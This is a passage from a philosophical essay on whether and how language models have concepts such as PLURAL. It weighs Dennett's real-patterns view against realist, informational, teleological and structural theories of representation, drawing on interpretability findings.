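
Roeder and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2021, under three conditions. The models must assign exactly the same probabilities and have the same number of activations per token. The texts and tokens must also be varied enough to use every dimension of the activation space, which is called the diversity condition.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the last two conditions. Without them, the matrix relates only the part of the activations that affects the probabilities, and the rest can differ in any way. The paper also proves that some linear properties hold either in all models with the same probabilities or in none. For example, a weighted sum of one model's activations for a text might predict how that model would answer "Is the text written in English?" If the property depends only on the part that affects the probabilities,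 some weighted sum will predict the answer in every model with the same probabilities.

These theorems have limited practical application because no two separately trained models assign exactly the same probabilities. Like other mathematical arguments about linear representations, they also apply only to the last layer.

Even when all the conditions hold, a shared space doesn't determine which directions in it are concepts. In the two-number example from the start, the activations (2, 1) and the weights (0.6, 0.8) gave a score of 2. Suppose an equivalent model doubles the first activation, giving (4, 1). The weights (0.3, 0.8) then give the same score, and a probe for grammatical number works equally well in both models, but so does a probe for any mixture of number and tense. The conversion doesn't preserve right angles either. The weights (0.8, −0.6) were at right angles to (0.6, 0.8),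 but their counterpart in the second model, (0.4, −0.6), isn't at right angles to (0.3, 0.8).

### Can sparsity pick out the concepts?

A theorem about sparse descriptions does pick out directions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a network builds its activations from a large stock of features, using at most a small number K for each text, and that the features can be recovered from the activations. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, in sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other set of features can describe the activations exactly with fewer features per text. A set with fewer features in total would need at least twice as many for some texts.

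The varied strengths rule out merged features. A single direction for "blue square" can reproduce blue and square only in one fixed proportion, so it fails when the proportion changes. But the assumption about combinations is strict. For example, a network with separate features for singular and plural subjects would violate it, because no subject is both.

Peng and colleagues derived predictions from the hypothesis that such features exist and tested them on two embedding models, which turn a text into one list of numbers. They don't claim to have proved the hypothesis. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary they tried, up to 131,072 features. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further, which would explain why features seem to split. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text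 shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a standard method that doesn't look for sparse descriptions.

Peng and colleagues' result is the best evidence so far that some features don't depend on the researcher's choices. It is hard to reconcile with Paulo and Belrose's finding that the overlap between features learned from different random seeds falls as dictionaries grow. But the two teams studied different kinds of models, and Peng and colleagues stress that the number of active features has to be set correctly.

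### Does one of the descriptions have to be wrong?

Dennett would say that both patterns can be real. This fits the advice of Leask and colleagues to try dictionaries of several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Lasting disagreements like the one about Ella should also be rarer with networks, because researchers can run a network on thousands of variations of a disputed case, whereas Ella's death happened only once. If one attribution predicts better in some recognizable kind of case, they can use that to build a better description. Many of the remaining ties will be between descriptions that make the same predictions in different terms, which is closer to Davidson's example of temperature scales.

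Accepting several dictionaries has a drawback. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing every feature in a model to verify, for example, that it will never lie. If each dictionary leaves out features that another contains, checking every feature in one of them can't show that the model will never lie.

Another response is to treat only what all good descriptions share as real. Gerasimov and colleagues provide some support for this. They built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most reliably, and after brief further training these reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones. But what the descriptions share depends on which ones count as good. If preserving the model's predictions were enough, Ghosh and colleagues' 5-million-token autoencoder would qualify, and hardly any feature would be real. The feature for Supreme Court citations would also be excluded,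 although its explanation predicts well. Recurrence works better as evidence that a feature isn't an accident of training than as a test of whether it is real. Even then it isn't conclusive, because autoencoders trained with the same penalty may all make the same mistake.

A realist can insist that one description is correct even if nobody can tell which. Peng and colleagues' theorem gives this position limited support. If its assumptions hold, one dictionary is the most economical, but a follower of Dennett could also accept that dictionary for its economy. A realist needs a fact that decides between equally economical descriptions. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in their tiny networks and still had thousands of candidates, so that fact would have to come from a stricter requirement, such as accounting for every part of the network, or from something outside the network.

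This choice matters less for a single concept like PLURAL, because attributing it doesn't require a complete list of the network's features. Ghosh and colleagues also tested how well one feature from each dictionary could identify a concept chosen in advance. The autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens did about as well as those trained on 500 million, even though almost none of their features matched strictly.

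## Must something inside the network carry the concept?

Under the behavior-only version of Dennett's test, researchers can attribute the concept PLURAL to a network without finding a direction for it in the network's activations. Many realists think this test attributes concepts too easily. They hold that a system has a concept only if a distinct state inside it stands for the category and helps to cause what the system does. On their view, successful prediction may be evidence for such a state, but if the state doesn't exist, the attribution is false, no matter how many bits it saves in describing the network's behavior.

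### Fodor's inner code

The best-known argument for such states is Fodor's. We might explain why Mary walks to the refrigerator by saying that she wants orange juice and believes there is some in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor took a belief to be a relation between a person and a sentence in an inner language, often called Mentalese. On this view, thinking is a chain of such sentences, each causing the next. A concept is a Mentalese word together with what it refers to, so anyone who has the concept PLURAL has a Mentalese word for plurals, and the same word recurs in all their thoughts about plurals.

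In 1975 Fodor argued for inner symbols from the success of psychology. The best theories of perception, decision-making and language comprehension described computations on such symbols, and we normally believe in the things our best theories need. Fodor thought he was only making explicit what cognitive scientists already took for granted, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* points out.

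The argument depends on those theories, and in the 1980s neural networks became a serious alternative to them. Everyday psychology also doesn't support the argument. We can use it to predict that Mary will open the refrigerator without assuming that there are symbols in her head, so Dennett could accept every such prediction.

Fodor had another argument that doesn't depend on any particular theory. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor thought this was because both thoughts contain the same three inner words in a different order. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this favors symbol-manipulating models over neural networks.

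Language models also handle "The keys to the cabinet" and "The cabinet for the keys" alike, and in pythia-1b one direction encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, whichever noun is the subject. This looks a little like a word that recurs inside the network. But Fodor required a complex thought to contain its simpler parts, and a list of activations doesn't come divided into parts. For example, the point (3, 1) can be split into an east step and a north step, or equally well into a northeast step and a southeast step.

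### A machine with every answer on tape

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine to show that behavior can't settle whether something is intelligent. Its programmers list every hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might use the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each new sentence from the person, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

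The machine would give sensible replies to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the cleverness in its replies came from its programmers. He compared it with someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block claimed only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, rule out intelligence. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds process information differently from ours.

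Nobody could build the machine. If the questioner had only twenty turns and a million possible sentences for each, the list would need about 10¹²⁰ entries for the last reply alone, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block's argument, because a definition of intelligence should also give the right answer about machines that are merely possible.

On the behavior-only version of Dennett's test, the machine has PLURAL. If Aunt Bertha always makes her verbs agree, attributing PLURAL to the machine predicts its verbs in conversations nobody has had with it yet. The prediction also holds if we change "keys" to "key" in the question. By the same reasoning, the machine has most of Aunt Bertha's other concepts.

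The size of the table doesn't prevent this. Dennett's test measures the length of our description of the machine, and the table is the bit map. The attribution succeeds because we can give a far shorter description by describing Aunt Bertha and saying that the machine answers as she would. The regularity was in Aunt Bertha first, and the programmers copied it into the table one reply at a time.

The activation-based version gives a different answer. Between a question and its reply, the machine's inner state is just its position on the tape. If the programmers filed the conversations alphabetically, the position depends on spelling, and the concept PLURAL doesn't help describe it. An experimenter also couldn't change only whether the subject is singular or plural, because moving the machine to another position would make it continue a different conversation.

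This agrees with Block, but partly because of how the tape happens to be arranged. The programmers could have put all conversations about plural subjects in the second half of the tape, and a very simple probe could then read whether the subject is plural from the machine's position. If they also matched the two halves entry by entry, jumping from one half to the other would change only the subject's number. The machine would pass the activation-based version and still only look up replies. Someone who shares Block's intuition therefore needs a further condition on how the system produces its answers. Block admitted he couldn't say much about what "richness" the machine's processing lacked.

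A behaviorist can also resist the example itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One sign could be that the machine runs out of replies at the end of the hour. Block answered that the programmers could prepare for a test of any length, but a slightly longer test would still expose each machine they built.

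Language models are far too small to work this way throughout. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible texts of five tokens. Even if only one in a billion were English, a table that used one bit to record "is" or "are" for each would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits. The roughly 70 million weights of pythia-70m take up about 1.1 billion bits, nearly 300,000 times fewer. The model could still store answers for common phrases, but it has to produce the rest in some way that takes less storage.

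### The queen comes out early

Dennett's chess program poses the opposite problem, because the attribution seems right although nothing inside the program corresponds to it. In a 1977 review of Fodor's book, Dennett described a chess program's designer complaining that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, since an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that nothing in the program, at any level, meant "I should get my queen out early".

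Suppose most programs bring the queen out within ten moves in 20% of games, and this one does so in 90%. Someone who expects 20% needs about 2.1 bits per game to record whether it happened, while someone who knows the program's habit needs 0.47. The designer's remark takes 344 bits at eight bits per character, so including it makes the total record shorter after about 210 games.

Such a habit could easily arise without a rule about queens. Suppose the program looks a few moves ahead and gives higher scores to positions in which its pieces attack many squares. A queen in the open attacks more squares than any other piece, so the program will tend to bring it out. The habit has causes inside the program, but no separate part carries it, so an engineer couldn't find the habit and delete it. She could make the program give less weight to attacked squares, but it would then also play differently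 with its rooks and bishops.

In 1987, ten years after the review, Fodor accepted that some beliefs have no inner sentence. You believe there are no elephants on Jupiter, but you had probably never considered it until now. He therefore limited his theory to beliefs that play a part in someone's thinking, under the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He also distinguished inner symbols from the rules for handling them. The chess program has symbols for the positions on the board. Its moves fit a rule about the queen, but it never consults one, so it needs no symbol for the rule. People likewise draw logical conclusions without consulting the laws of logic.

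This reply protects Fodor's theory but weakens the case for it. If the designer's remark can be so useful without an inner sentence behind it, we can't conclude that Mary has an inner sentence just because it is useful to say that she believes there is juice in the refrigerator. To show that she has one, Fodor has to rely on detailed theories of how her mind works.

The example gives Dennett less support on concepts. The program must keep track of where its queen is, so something inside it stands for the queen, even though nothing inside it carries the thought about bringing the queen out early. The example thus shows that a system can have an attitude that nothing inside it carries, but not that it can have a concept that way.

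We can still ask whether a given concept in a language model is more like the chess program's queen or more like its habit of bringing the queen out early. PLURAL in pythia-1b is like the queen, because researchers can point to a direction and predict what happens when they change it. Futrell and Mahowald treat grammatical structure more like the habit when they compare it to our belief that the moon is not made of cheese.

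### Why GPT-2 gives Mary the milk

In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence, based on its answers to a wide range of tasks. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, objected to judging a model by its answers alone. If a child passes a psychological test, we have good reason to think the child does roughly what an adult does, because we know children's and adults' brains are similar. We know something similar about crows. We don't know it about language models, so a test that is good enough for children may not be good enough for them.

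A system can also get the right answers in the wrong way. Clever Hans, a horse famous around 1900, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was reacting to unintended cues from people who knew the answers. As Grzankowski acknowledges, further tests of his behavior were enough to discover this. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

Grzankowski's example from language models is GPT-2 Small, which Wang and colleagues studied in 2022. Given a sentence about John and Mary's shopping trip that ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this prediction to a group of attention heads that find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Although it would be natural to say from the prediction alone that the model knows what giving is, Grzankowski thinks that someone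 who understands the sentence would rely on the fact that people don't usually give things to themselves. He regards the model's procedure as closer to mechanical pattern matching than to thinking.

Grzankowski draws the opposite conclusion about Othello-GPT. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network and showed that the network uses it to choose its moves. Following Dretske, Grzankowski requires that a system use its representations because of what they represent, and he thinks Othello-GPT probably meets this condition. He calls this a real spark of intelligence.

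We can reach the same conclusion about GPT-2 by applying Dennett's test to its behavior. In "After John and Mary went to the shops, Mary laughed and John gave a bottle of milk to", both names occur twice, so the procedure leaves no name to output, but anyone who understands giving will still say "Mary". If the model has no other way of finding the answer, attributing GIVING to it will lead to false predictions about such sentences. Looking inside the model still helps, because few people would think to try this sentence without knowing the procedure.

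Grzankowski imagines two mortgage models that both reject every Hispanic American applicant. One represents ethnicity and uses it in its decisions. The other tracks a financially irrelevant property that happens, by a fluke, to coincide with being Hispanic American. He thinks both models should be shut down, but only the first is racist. Because the match is a fluke, we can invent an applicant with one property and not the other, and the two models will treat this applicant differently. The case is harder if no such applicant is possible, because then no test of behavior would tell the models apart. On the behavior-only version, either both models would have the concept of ethnicity or neither would. A realist could still say that they differ, and so could someone who uses the activation-based version, provided that ethnicity helps to describe the activations of only one of them.

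### How tidy are the mechanisms?

Grzankowski's approach assumes that researchers can find out which procedure a model uses. In a commentary quoted by Futrell and Mahowald, Millière hopes that researchers can "test, in unprecedented detail, which algorithms statistical learners converge on to solve linguistic tasks". On this view, linguists could go beyond saying that SUBJECT helps to predict a model's verbs and find out whether the model computes something like the subject of a sentence or uses a different method.

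Futrell and Mahowald share his interest in this research but expect messier results. They think researchers are unlikely to find a recognizable textbook algorithm, because a network's computation is spread over many units. Researchers can more realistically hope to show, for example, that changing one part of a network has similar effects on several related constructions. Even then, researchers can find structure that isn't there if their tools are too flexible.

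Brains are as untidy as large networks. Futrell and Mahowald say that if linguistic competence required a circuit that computes some function exactly, neither a large network nor a person would have it. They suggest that we may have to accept that competence is a matter of degree. This is a serious difficulty for a realist who requires each concept to have one neat vehicle, since people would then have few concepts. It is less of a difficulty for a realist who allows a vehicle to be spread out, approximate and backed up by other routes.

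The evidence so far partly supports both sides. We can write down GPT-2's procedure for finding the name in three steps, and much of the route for number in pythia-1b runs through a single attention head. But pythia-1b also has a weaker second route for number, and the units of Othello-GPT follow hundreds of partial rules. Networks often don't use a single algorithm for a task, but it would be wrong to call them too complicated to understand.

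### One bridge, many descriptions

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose a standard for concepts that allows for some of this mess. They start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts or aspects are connected. A model has what they call conceptual understanding if it forms a feature that connects the different ways one thing can appear. For example, "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and "the orange bridge in SF" share hardly any words with "Golden Gate Bridge", but a model that predicts text well has to treat all three phrases as referring to the same bridge.

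The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic boosted in 2024 is their main example. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses are specific to the bridge. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge. Other features respond to a wider range of inputs. One for eyes responds to the word in various languages, the colon in a typed smiley and computer code that draws eyes.

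Forming such features lets a network use fewer connections. Suppose the bridge can be described in 200 ways and affects 50 kinds of prediction. Connecting each description to each prediction separately would take 10,000 connections, but routing them all through one feature would take 250. Block's machine didn't need to save space, because its tape could be as long as the programmers liked. A network has a limited number of weights, so if it behaves consistently in a very wide range of cases, it probably has some shared inner state behind its behavior.

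Beckmann and Queloz point to networks that appear to memorize their training data for a long time and then suddenly begin to get new cases right. When this happens, the network's own description length usually falls. The network seems to replace something like Block's table with something more compact. This gives realists a better argument than Fodor's appeal to psychology, though not a conclusive one, since a network can also rely on many overlapping shortcuts.

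The evidence that the bridge feature has a causal role is weaker than Beckmann and Queloz suggest, because setting it to ten times its normal maximum doesn't show how much it affects the output in ordinary use. They are more cautious about models as a whole. They think good mechanisms exist alongside shallow ones in the same model, so we should ask which kind is responsible for a particular task. For example, a model could use a feature for the bridge when it answers a question about San Francisco and a memorized phrase when it completes a slogan.

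### Used by the network or only by us

Probes can read many properties from a network's activations, so a realist needs some way to decide which of them are concepts the network has. One answer comes from how training works. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a network learns to distinguish two things only if this helps it predict the next token. It would never learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so made no difference to its predictions. This lets us separate states that are useful to the network from states that are useful only to the people who study it. A probe might be able to read "this sentence has an odd number of letters" from the activations, but that wouldn't be the network's concept if nothing later in the network used it.

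Dennett's followers can accept this distinction, because interventions will reveal it. The two sides will then agree about most concepts in actual models. They will still disagree about Block's machine and about patterns that help predict a system's behavior without corresponding to any state it uses, such as a chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early.

A state might also seem to deserve special treatment if the model can report it as well as use it. People can often say which concept they are applying, so such a state might seem more fully the model's own. But Futrell and Mahowald suggest that a language model may use an entirely different system to answer explicit questions about grammar than it does to produce ordinary text. A model trained on many grammar books could explain agreement perfectly without using the state that selects its verbs.

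One could test this by changing the number direction while the model processes "The key to the cabinet" and then asking it whether the subject was singular or plural. If it prefers "are" as the next word and also answers "plural", the same state probably supports both responses. If it prefers "are" but answers "singular", its answer relies on something else, perhaps the word "key".

Children make verbs agree with their subjects long before they can say what a plural is, so having a concept can't require being able to report it. But a state inside a model that affects both the verbs it uses and what it says about them helps predict more of its behavior than a state that affects only the verbs. That gives both realists and followers of Dennett a reason to take the first kind of state more seriously.

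## Does a predictive pattern fix what the concept is about?

Even when a network uses a state to choose verbs and to answer questions about them, we can still ask what the state represents. Suppose everyone agrees that the position of pythia-1b's activations along one direction is the vehicle of a concept of number. A realist about content wants a further fact that determines when this state is accurate.

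Someone might write "The scissors on the table" about a single pair. The activations would fall on the plural side, and the model would prefer "are". This state is mistaken if it means MORE THAN ONE, but if it means PLURAL it is correct, because "scissors" takes a plural verb. The activations and the verb are the same on both readings.

Philosophers call content normative because a state must have content to be wrong, rather than just unusual or inconvenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. Its truth depends on the weather, but also on its being a belief about sunshine. If it were a belief that today is hot, the same weather might make it false.

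### When noise counts as a mistake

A dot that breaks the bars in one of Dennett's frames counts as noise because someone describes the frame as bar code. Another description would count other dots as noise, so the dot isn't mistaken about anything. Similarly, which of a network's outputs count as errors can depend on how someone describes its behavior.

Suppose researchers run a model on a set of openings, half of which have plural subjects. The activations fall on the plural side for every plural subject and for a further 4% of the openings, which have a singular subject followed by two plural nouns, as in "The key to the cabinets in the hallways". Researchers can describe the state as "plural" and list those 4% as exceptions, or describe it as "plural or followed by two plural nouns". The second description has no exceptions, but the extra words take 256 bits.

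| Openings | Bits to list the exceptions to "plural" | Bits for the extra words | Mistakes according to the shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 | 256 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 485 | 256 | 0 |

The model is the same in both rows, but its mistakes disappear once researchers have recorded enough of its behavior, because a perfect description of what any system does would leave no exceptions to count as mistakes.

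Fodor called a general version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If a state responds to zebras and occasionally to painted mules, why does it mean "zebra" and not "zebra or painted mule"? *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to answer this question.

A follower of Dennett can answer that what counts as an error depends on the purpose of the person interpreting the model. Someone who wants the model to write good English will treat the hallway openings as errors, while someone who only wants to predict its output will include them in the rule. Dennett accepted a similar result for a machine whose errors depend on which Turing machine we take it to be. For a realist, if the standard comes from the person, the model itself hasn't misrepresented anything.

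### Does a representation have to be capable of error?

In 2023 Harding proposed three criteria for representation in language models, similar to the conditions Millière and Buckner find in naturalistic theories. A model's activations represent a property, such as a word's part of speech, only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform a task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

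In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) keeps versions of the first two criteria and drops the third. He holds that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information to produce robust behavior related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behavior. Behavior is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. He offers these conditions as jointly sufficient but doesn't claim that they are necessary.

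The main motivation for the third criterion is that accurate representations explain success and inaccurate ones explain failure. Yetman drops the criterion because he thinks the link is looser, since whether a representation helps depends on how the system uses it. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right will serve a driver who stays on the highways, while a perfect map will reliably mislead someone who holds it upside down.

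The examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together. But they rely on our knowing that the first map is wrong about the side streets, which we know because it is a map of Toronto. Yetman doesn't offer a theory of what gives a network's states their content, and he leaves open whether the states represent only text or also the world. The number direction could meet his four conditions for PLURAL and, if the model also handles quantities reliably, for MORE THAN ONE. Meeting the conditions is good evidence that a state represents something, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the scissors.

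### What the state carries information about

Several theories try to explain what else could fix what a concept is about, without appealing to anyone's interpretation. Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main ones and argue that language models meet the conditions of each.

Informational theories start from the way smoke indicates fire. On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1, given the state and the right background conditions. In the example, 540 of every 1,000 openings put the activations on the plural side, and 500 of those have plural subjects, so the probability of a plural subject is only about 93%. The state carries only the information that the subject is plural or two plural nouns follow it, so the strict definition favors the gerrymandered content.

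Looser definitions require only that a state raise the probability of what it is about. But a state that raises the probability that the subject is plural also raises the probability that the sentence is about several things and that the next word is "are", so a successful probe doesn't show which of these the state is about.

Dretske tried to allow for error by having a learning period fix a state's content. The state keeps meaning whatever it indicated by the end of that period, so later departures can be mistakes. For a network, the end of training is a natural cutoff. But this cutoff doesn't help with the hallway openings if the model already responded to them the same way when training ended.

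Fodor's solution was that painted mules cause thoughts of zebras only because zebras do, while zebras would cause them even if painted mules didn't. The corresponding claim about the model would be that its response to hallway openings depends on its response to plural subjects, and not the other way round. Researchers could look for evidence by disabling each response and checking whether the other survives. A follower of Dennett can welcome this test, because its results are more behavior for a description to predict. If the hallway response does depend on the plural one, a description that treats the hallway cases as side effects of PLURAL may well be shorter.

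### What training selected the state for

Teleological theories use a state's function as the standard for whether it represents correctly. A heart that stops pumping is failing, whatever anyone thinks of it, because hearts exist as a result of pumping blood. Similarly, a state whose function is to indicate a condition misrepresents when it occurs without that condition. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says that explaining error is an advantage of these theories over other naturalistic ones. He adds that they are controversial because they make the content of an organism's present thoughts depend on its history.

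Donald Davidson's Swampman is the standard example of that difficulty. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate talks and behaves as he does, but neither evolution nor learning has given its states a function, so on a strict teleological theory it has no thoughts about anything.

A language model does have a history, since training kept the changes to its weights that reduced prediction error. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this close enough to natural selection. They note that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error, but they see no reason why this difference should matter to the theory.

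This theory gives clear answers for PLURAL. The training text contained sentences like "The scissors are on the table", so a state on the plural side after "scissors" helped the model predict the verb. The state was performing its function, and it isn't mistaken about the single pair. A state on the plural side after "The key to the cabinets in the hallways" mostly made the prediction worse, since most writers continue with "is". That response is an error by a standard that comes from the model's training history, even if a longer rule would predict the response perfectly.

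The standard is still less definite than it looks. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to teleological theories is that they can't assign determinate functions. Frogs and toads catch flies by snapping at small dark moving things. Goldstein and Levinstein report Karen Neander's view that the toad's perceptual state represents small, dark, moving objects. On Nicholas Shea's view, the frog's task is to catch flies or nutritious objects, because catching them is how snapping benefited its ancestors. A frog that snaps at a drifting speck of dirt is right on Neander's account and wrong on Shea's. Likewise, training might have selected the number state for indicating plural subjects or for indicating that a plural verb is likely. These differ where writers commonly make agreement mistakes.

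### Maps that fit too many places

Structural theories compare representations to maps. In a rat's hippocampus, certain cells are active when the animal is in certain places, and cells for neighboring places tend to be active together. The relations among the cells therefore mirror the relations among the places. This pattern of relations makes the cells a map, so they don't have to be arranged like the places.

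Researchers have found similar correspondences in language models. For example, the activations for color words partly mirror the similarities between the colors. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such correspondences can arise by chance. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's neurons could happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would say that the frog represents asteroids.

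Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. Its processing must respond to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well they match relations in the environment. The different hues of neurons could match something in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to the hues. The asteroids are ruled out because the frog's success does not depend on them.

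An experiment by Merullo and colleagues suggests that language models can meet the requirement about processing. When asked for the capital of Poland, a model added a list of numbers to its activations, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same list when the model was about to answer "China" could produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this isn't the whole mechanism, but the experiment is evidence that the model's processing uses the relation between a country's activations and its capital's.

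To decide whether the other requirement is met, we have to know what counts as success. Harding is willing to stipulate the task, but then the researcher's choice again decides what counts as an error. Williams instead looks for the task in the training history, so his structural theory relies on a teleological one to determine content.

### Text or world?

Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and the news hasn't spread. A model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw". Williams uses this case to separate two tasks. The answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to produce the most likely next word, because most people still write "Warsaw".

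He argues that the first stage of training, in which the model only predicts text, rewards likely words whether or not they are true. Many chatbots then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and that network's scores guide further training. This stage can reward an answer because it is true. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) attributes a similar view to Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière.

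The argument is partly right, but raters can only reward what they believe. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would keep rewarding "Warsaw". *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues more generally that a language model has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its training data and feedback, and that these people can distort those truths. Feedback ties the model's answers to the world more closely when raters look things up.

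Ruyant draws a more skeptical conclusion in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, arguing that a model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have constructed. On this view, when a model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the output stands for the English word and not for a kind of astronomical object. One of his reasons is that tokens are often only parts of words, as when a model splits "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". These pieces can stand for parts of a word but not for parts of anything in the world. This argument is reasonable for tokens, but it has little bearing on activations further inside the network, where the pieces of a word can combine into one state.

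A state can also carry information about the world through text. Yetman compares this with vision. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain treats their activity as information about objects. Goldstein and Levinstein add that representing the world can help a model predict text, since a model that represents some physics will predict a physics textbook better.

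To find out which kind of content a state has, researchers can look for cases where patterns in text don't match patterns in the world. For number, "scissors" takes a plural verb even when there is one pair, and "furniture" takes a singular verb even when there are six pieces. If a state treats one pair of scissors as plural and six pieces of furniture as singular, it tracks grammar, and if it does the reverse, it tracks how many things there are. A model could have both states and use one for verbs and the other for arithmetic problems.

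Williams proposes a similar test for capitals. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust a layer's activations to match more closely either the actual capitals or how often the words occur together, and see which change improves the model's performance more. For a model that has only learned to predict text, better performance would mean giving likelier words, but it might still rely on the actual capitals as an intermediate step.

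Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. When they pushed two models' activations away from the true coordinates of a city, the models became much worse at naming its country. Pushing them closer to the true coordinates helped only slightly. As Williams points out, they measured success by the true answer, although both models had learned only to predict text, and they didn't test a rival structure made of word patterns. Their result shows that the models use something that corresponds to geography, but not that this correspondence explains the models' success better than one with text would.

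None of these tests favors the realist over the follower of Dennett. Both can say that the state that separates "furniture" from "scissors" by grammar has the content PLURAL, because that description predicts more. They disagree about what happens if Poland moves its capital to Kraków. A model frozen before the move will still say "Warsaw" whether its concept is CAPITAL OF POLAND or USUALLY CALLED THE CAPITAL OF POLAND, and no further test of that model will show whether applying its concept to Warsaw has become inaccurate.

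### Is a network's content only on loan?

John Searle's objection applies to any account that explains content by interpretation. He distinguished meaning that something has in its own right from meaning that it derives from people. The sentences in a cookbook mean something because people write and read them, whereas thoughts, according to Searle, mean something without a reader. On his view, any meaning in a language model is derived, like the cookbook's. It may be useful to describe the model as having the concept PLURAL, but the concept is ours. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Stevan Harnad's similar demand that the meaning of a system's symbols be intrinsic to it rather than "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

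Dennett answered part of this by arguing that a pattern exists whether or not anyone finds it. That largely works for networks, because noticing a regularity in a model doesn't create it. But it doesn't determine which of several patterns is the concept's content. "Plural" and "plural or followed by two plural nouns" both save bits, and both patterns exist before anyone looks.

Dennett also argued that human content is no less derived. In 1987 he imagined an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state whenever it accepts a quarter. Its owners ship it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight. The state's job is now to register the local coin, though accepting that coin would have been a mistake in New York. The state's meaning depends on what the machine is there to do, so no fact inside the machine settles it.

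Searle could agree, since the owners decide what the machine is for. Dennett replied that we are in a similar position, with natural selection in place of the owners. He imagined someone who wants to be frozen for centuries and builds a robot to keep the body safe. The robot would have to make its own plans, although all its aims would come from the sleeper's. He suggested that our genes relate to us roughly as the sleeper relates to the robot.

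One can object that natural selection doesn't interpret anything, so a brain state that gets its meaning from selection doesn't get it from a mind. That is a fair criticism of the word "derived", but it helps the case for networks. If a process without understanding can give states a meaning of their own, training might do so too. The makers of pythia-1b chose the goal of predicting text, but they didn't choose the number direction or its function. If only minds can confer meaning, evolution can't explain where human meaning comes from, and Searle needs another explanation. He proposed that brains have causal powers that a program lacks, but no measurement of a network's activations could confirm or refute that.

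So the reply shows that a network's content isn't second-rate merely because it has a source, but it does this by appealing to selection rather than compression. Anyone who defends the real-patterns account this way is relying on the main idea of the teleological theories, and faces the same trouble over frogs and flies.

### Patterns for creatures who already have concepts

Describing and predicting seem to be things that thinkers do. If having a concept means that someone can usefully describe you as having it, the describer must already have concepts, and we have to explain those too. For example, the 336-bit rule about plurals was short only because its receiver already had the concept PLURAL.

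Dennett's point that a pattern can exist without anyone finding it also helps here. A program that states the reading rule for a very simple machine can replace the receiver. The combined length of the program and the exceptions is a definite number even if nobody calculates it, so the definition doesn't require a being that already has the concept PLURAL.

For MORE THAN ONE, the program needs data beyond the model's input. A sentence about scissors on a table doesn't always specify whether there is one pair or three, so the data would have to include a record of the table. Someone who leaves such records out will find only patterns in text. The choice of data can therefore settle in advance whether a state looks as if it is about the world, though this doesn't make the account circular.

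Purposes are harder to deal with, because if a network had PLURAL only when the attribution helped someone enough, we would also have to explain that person's wants. A follower of Dennett can avoid this by leaving purposes out of the definition, since they don't change how many bits PLURAL saves on given cases. "The model has PLURAL" then becomes shorthand for a longer statement about particular cases. That statement isn't circular, though it will dissatisfy a realist who wanted a plain yes or no.

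### What would the two sides predict differently?

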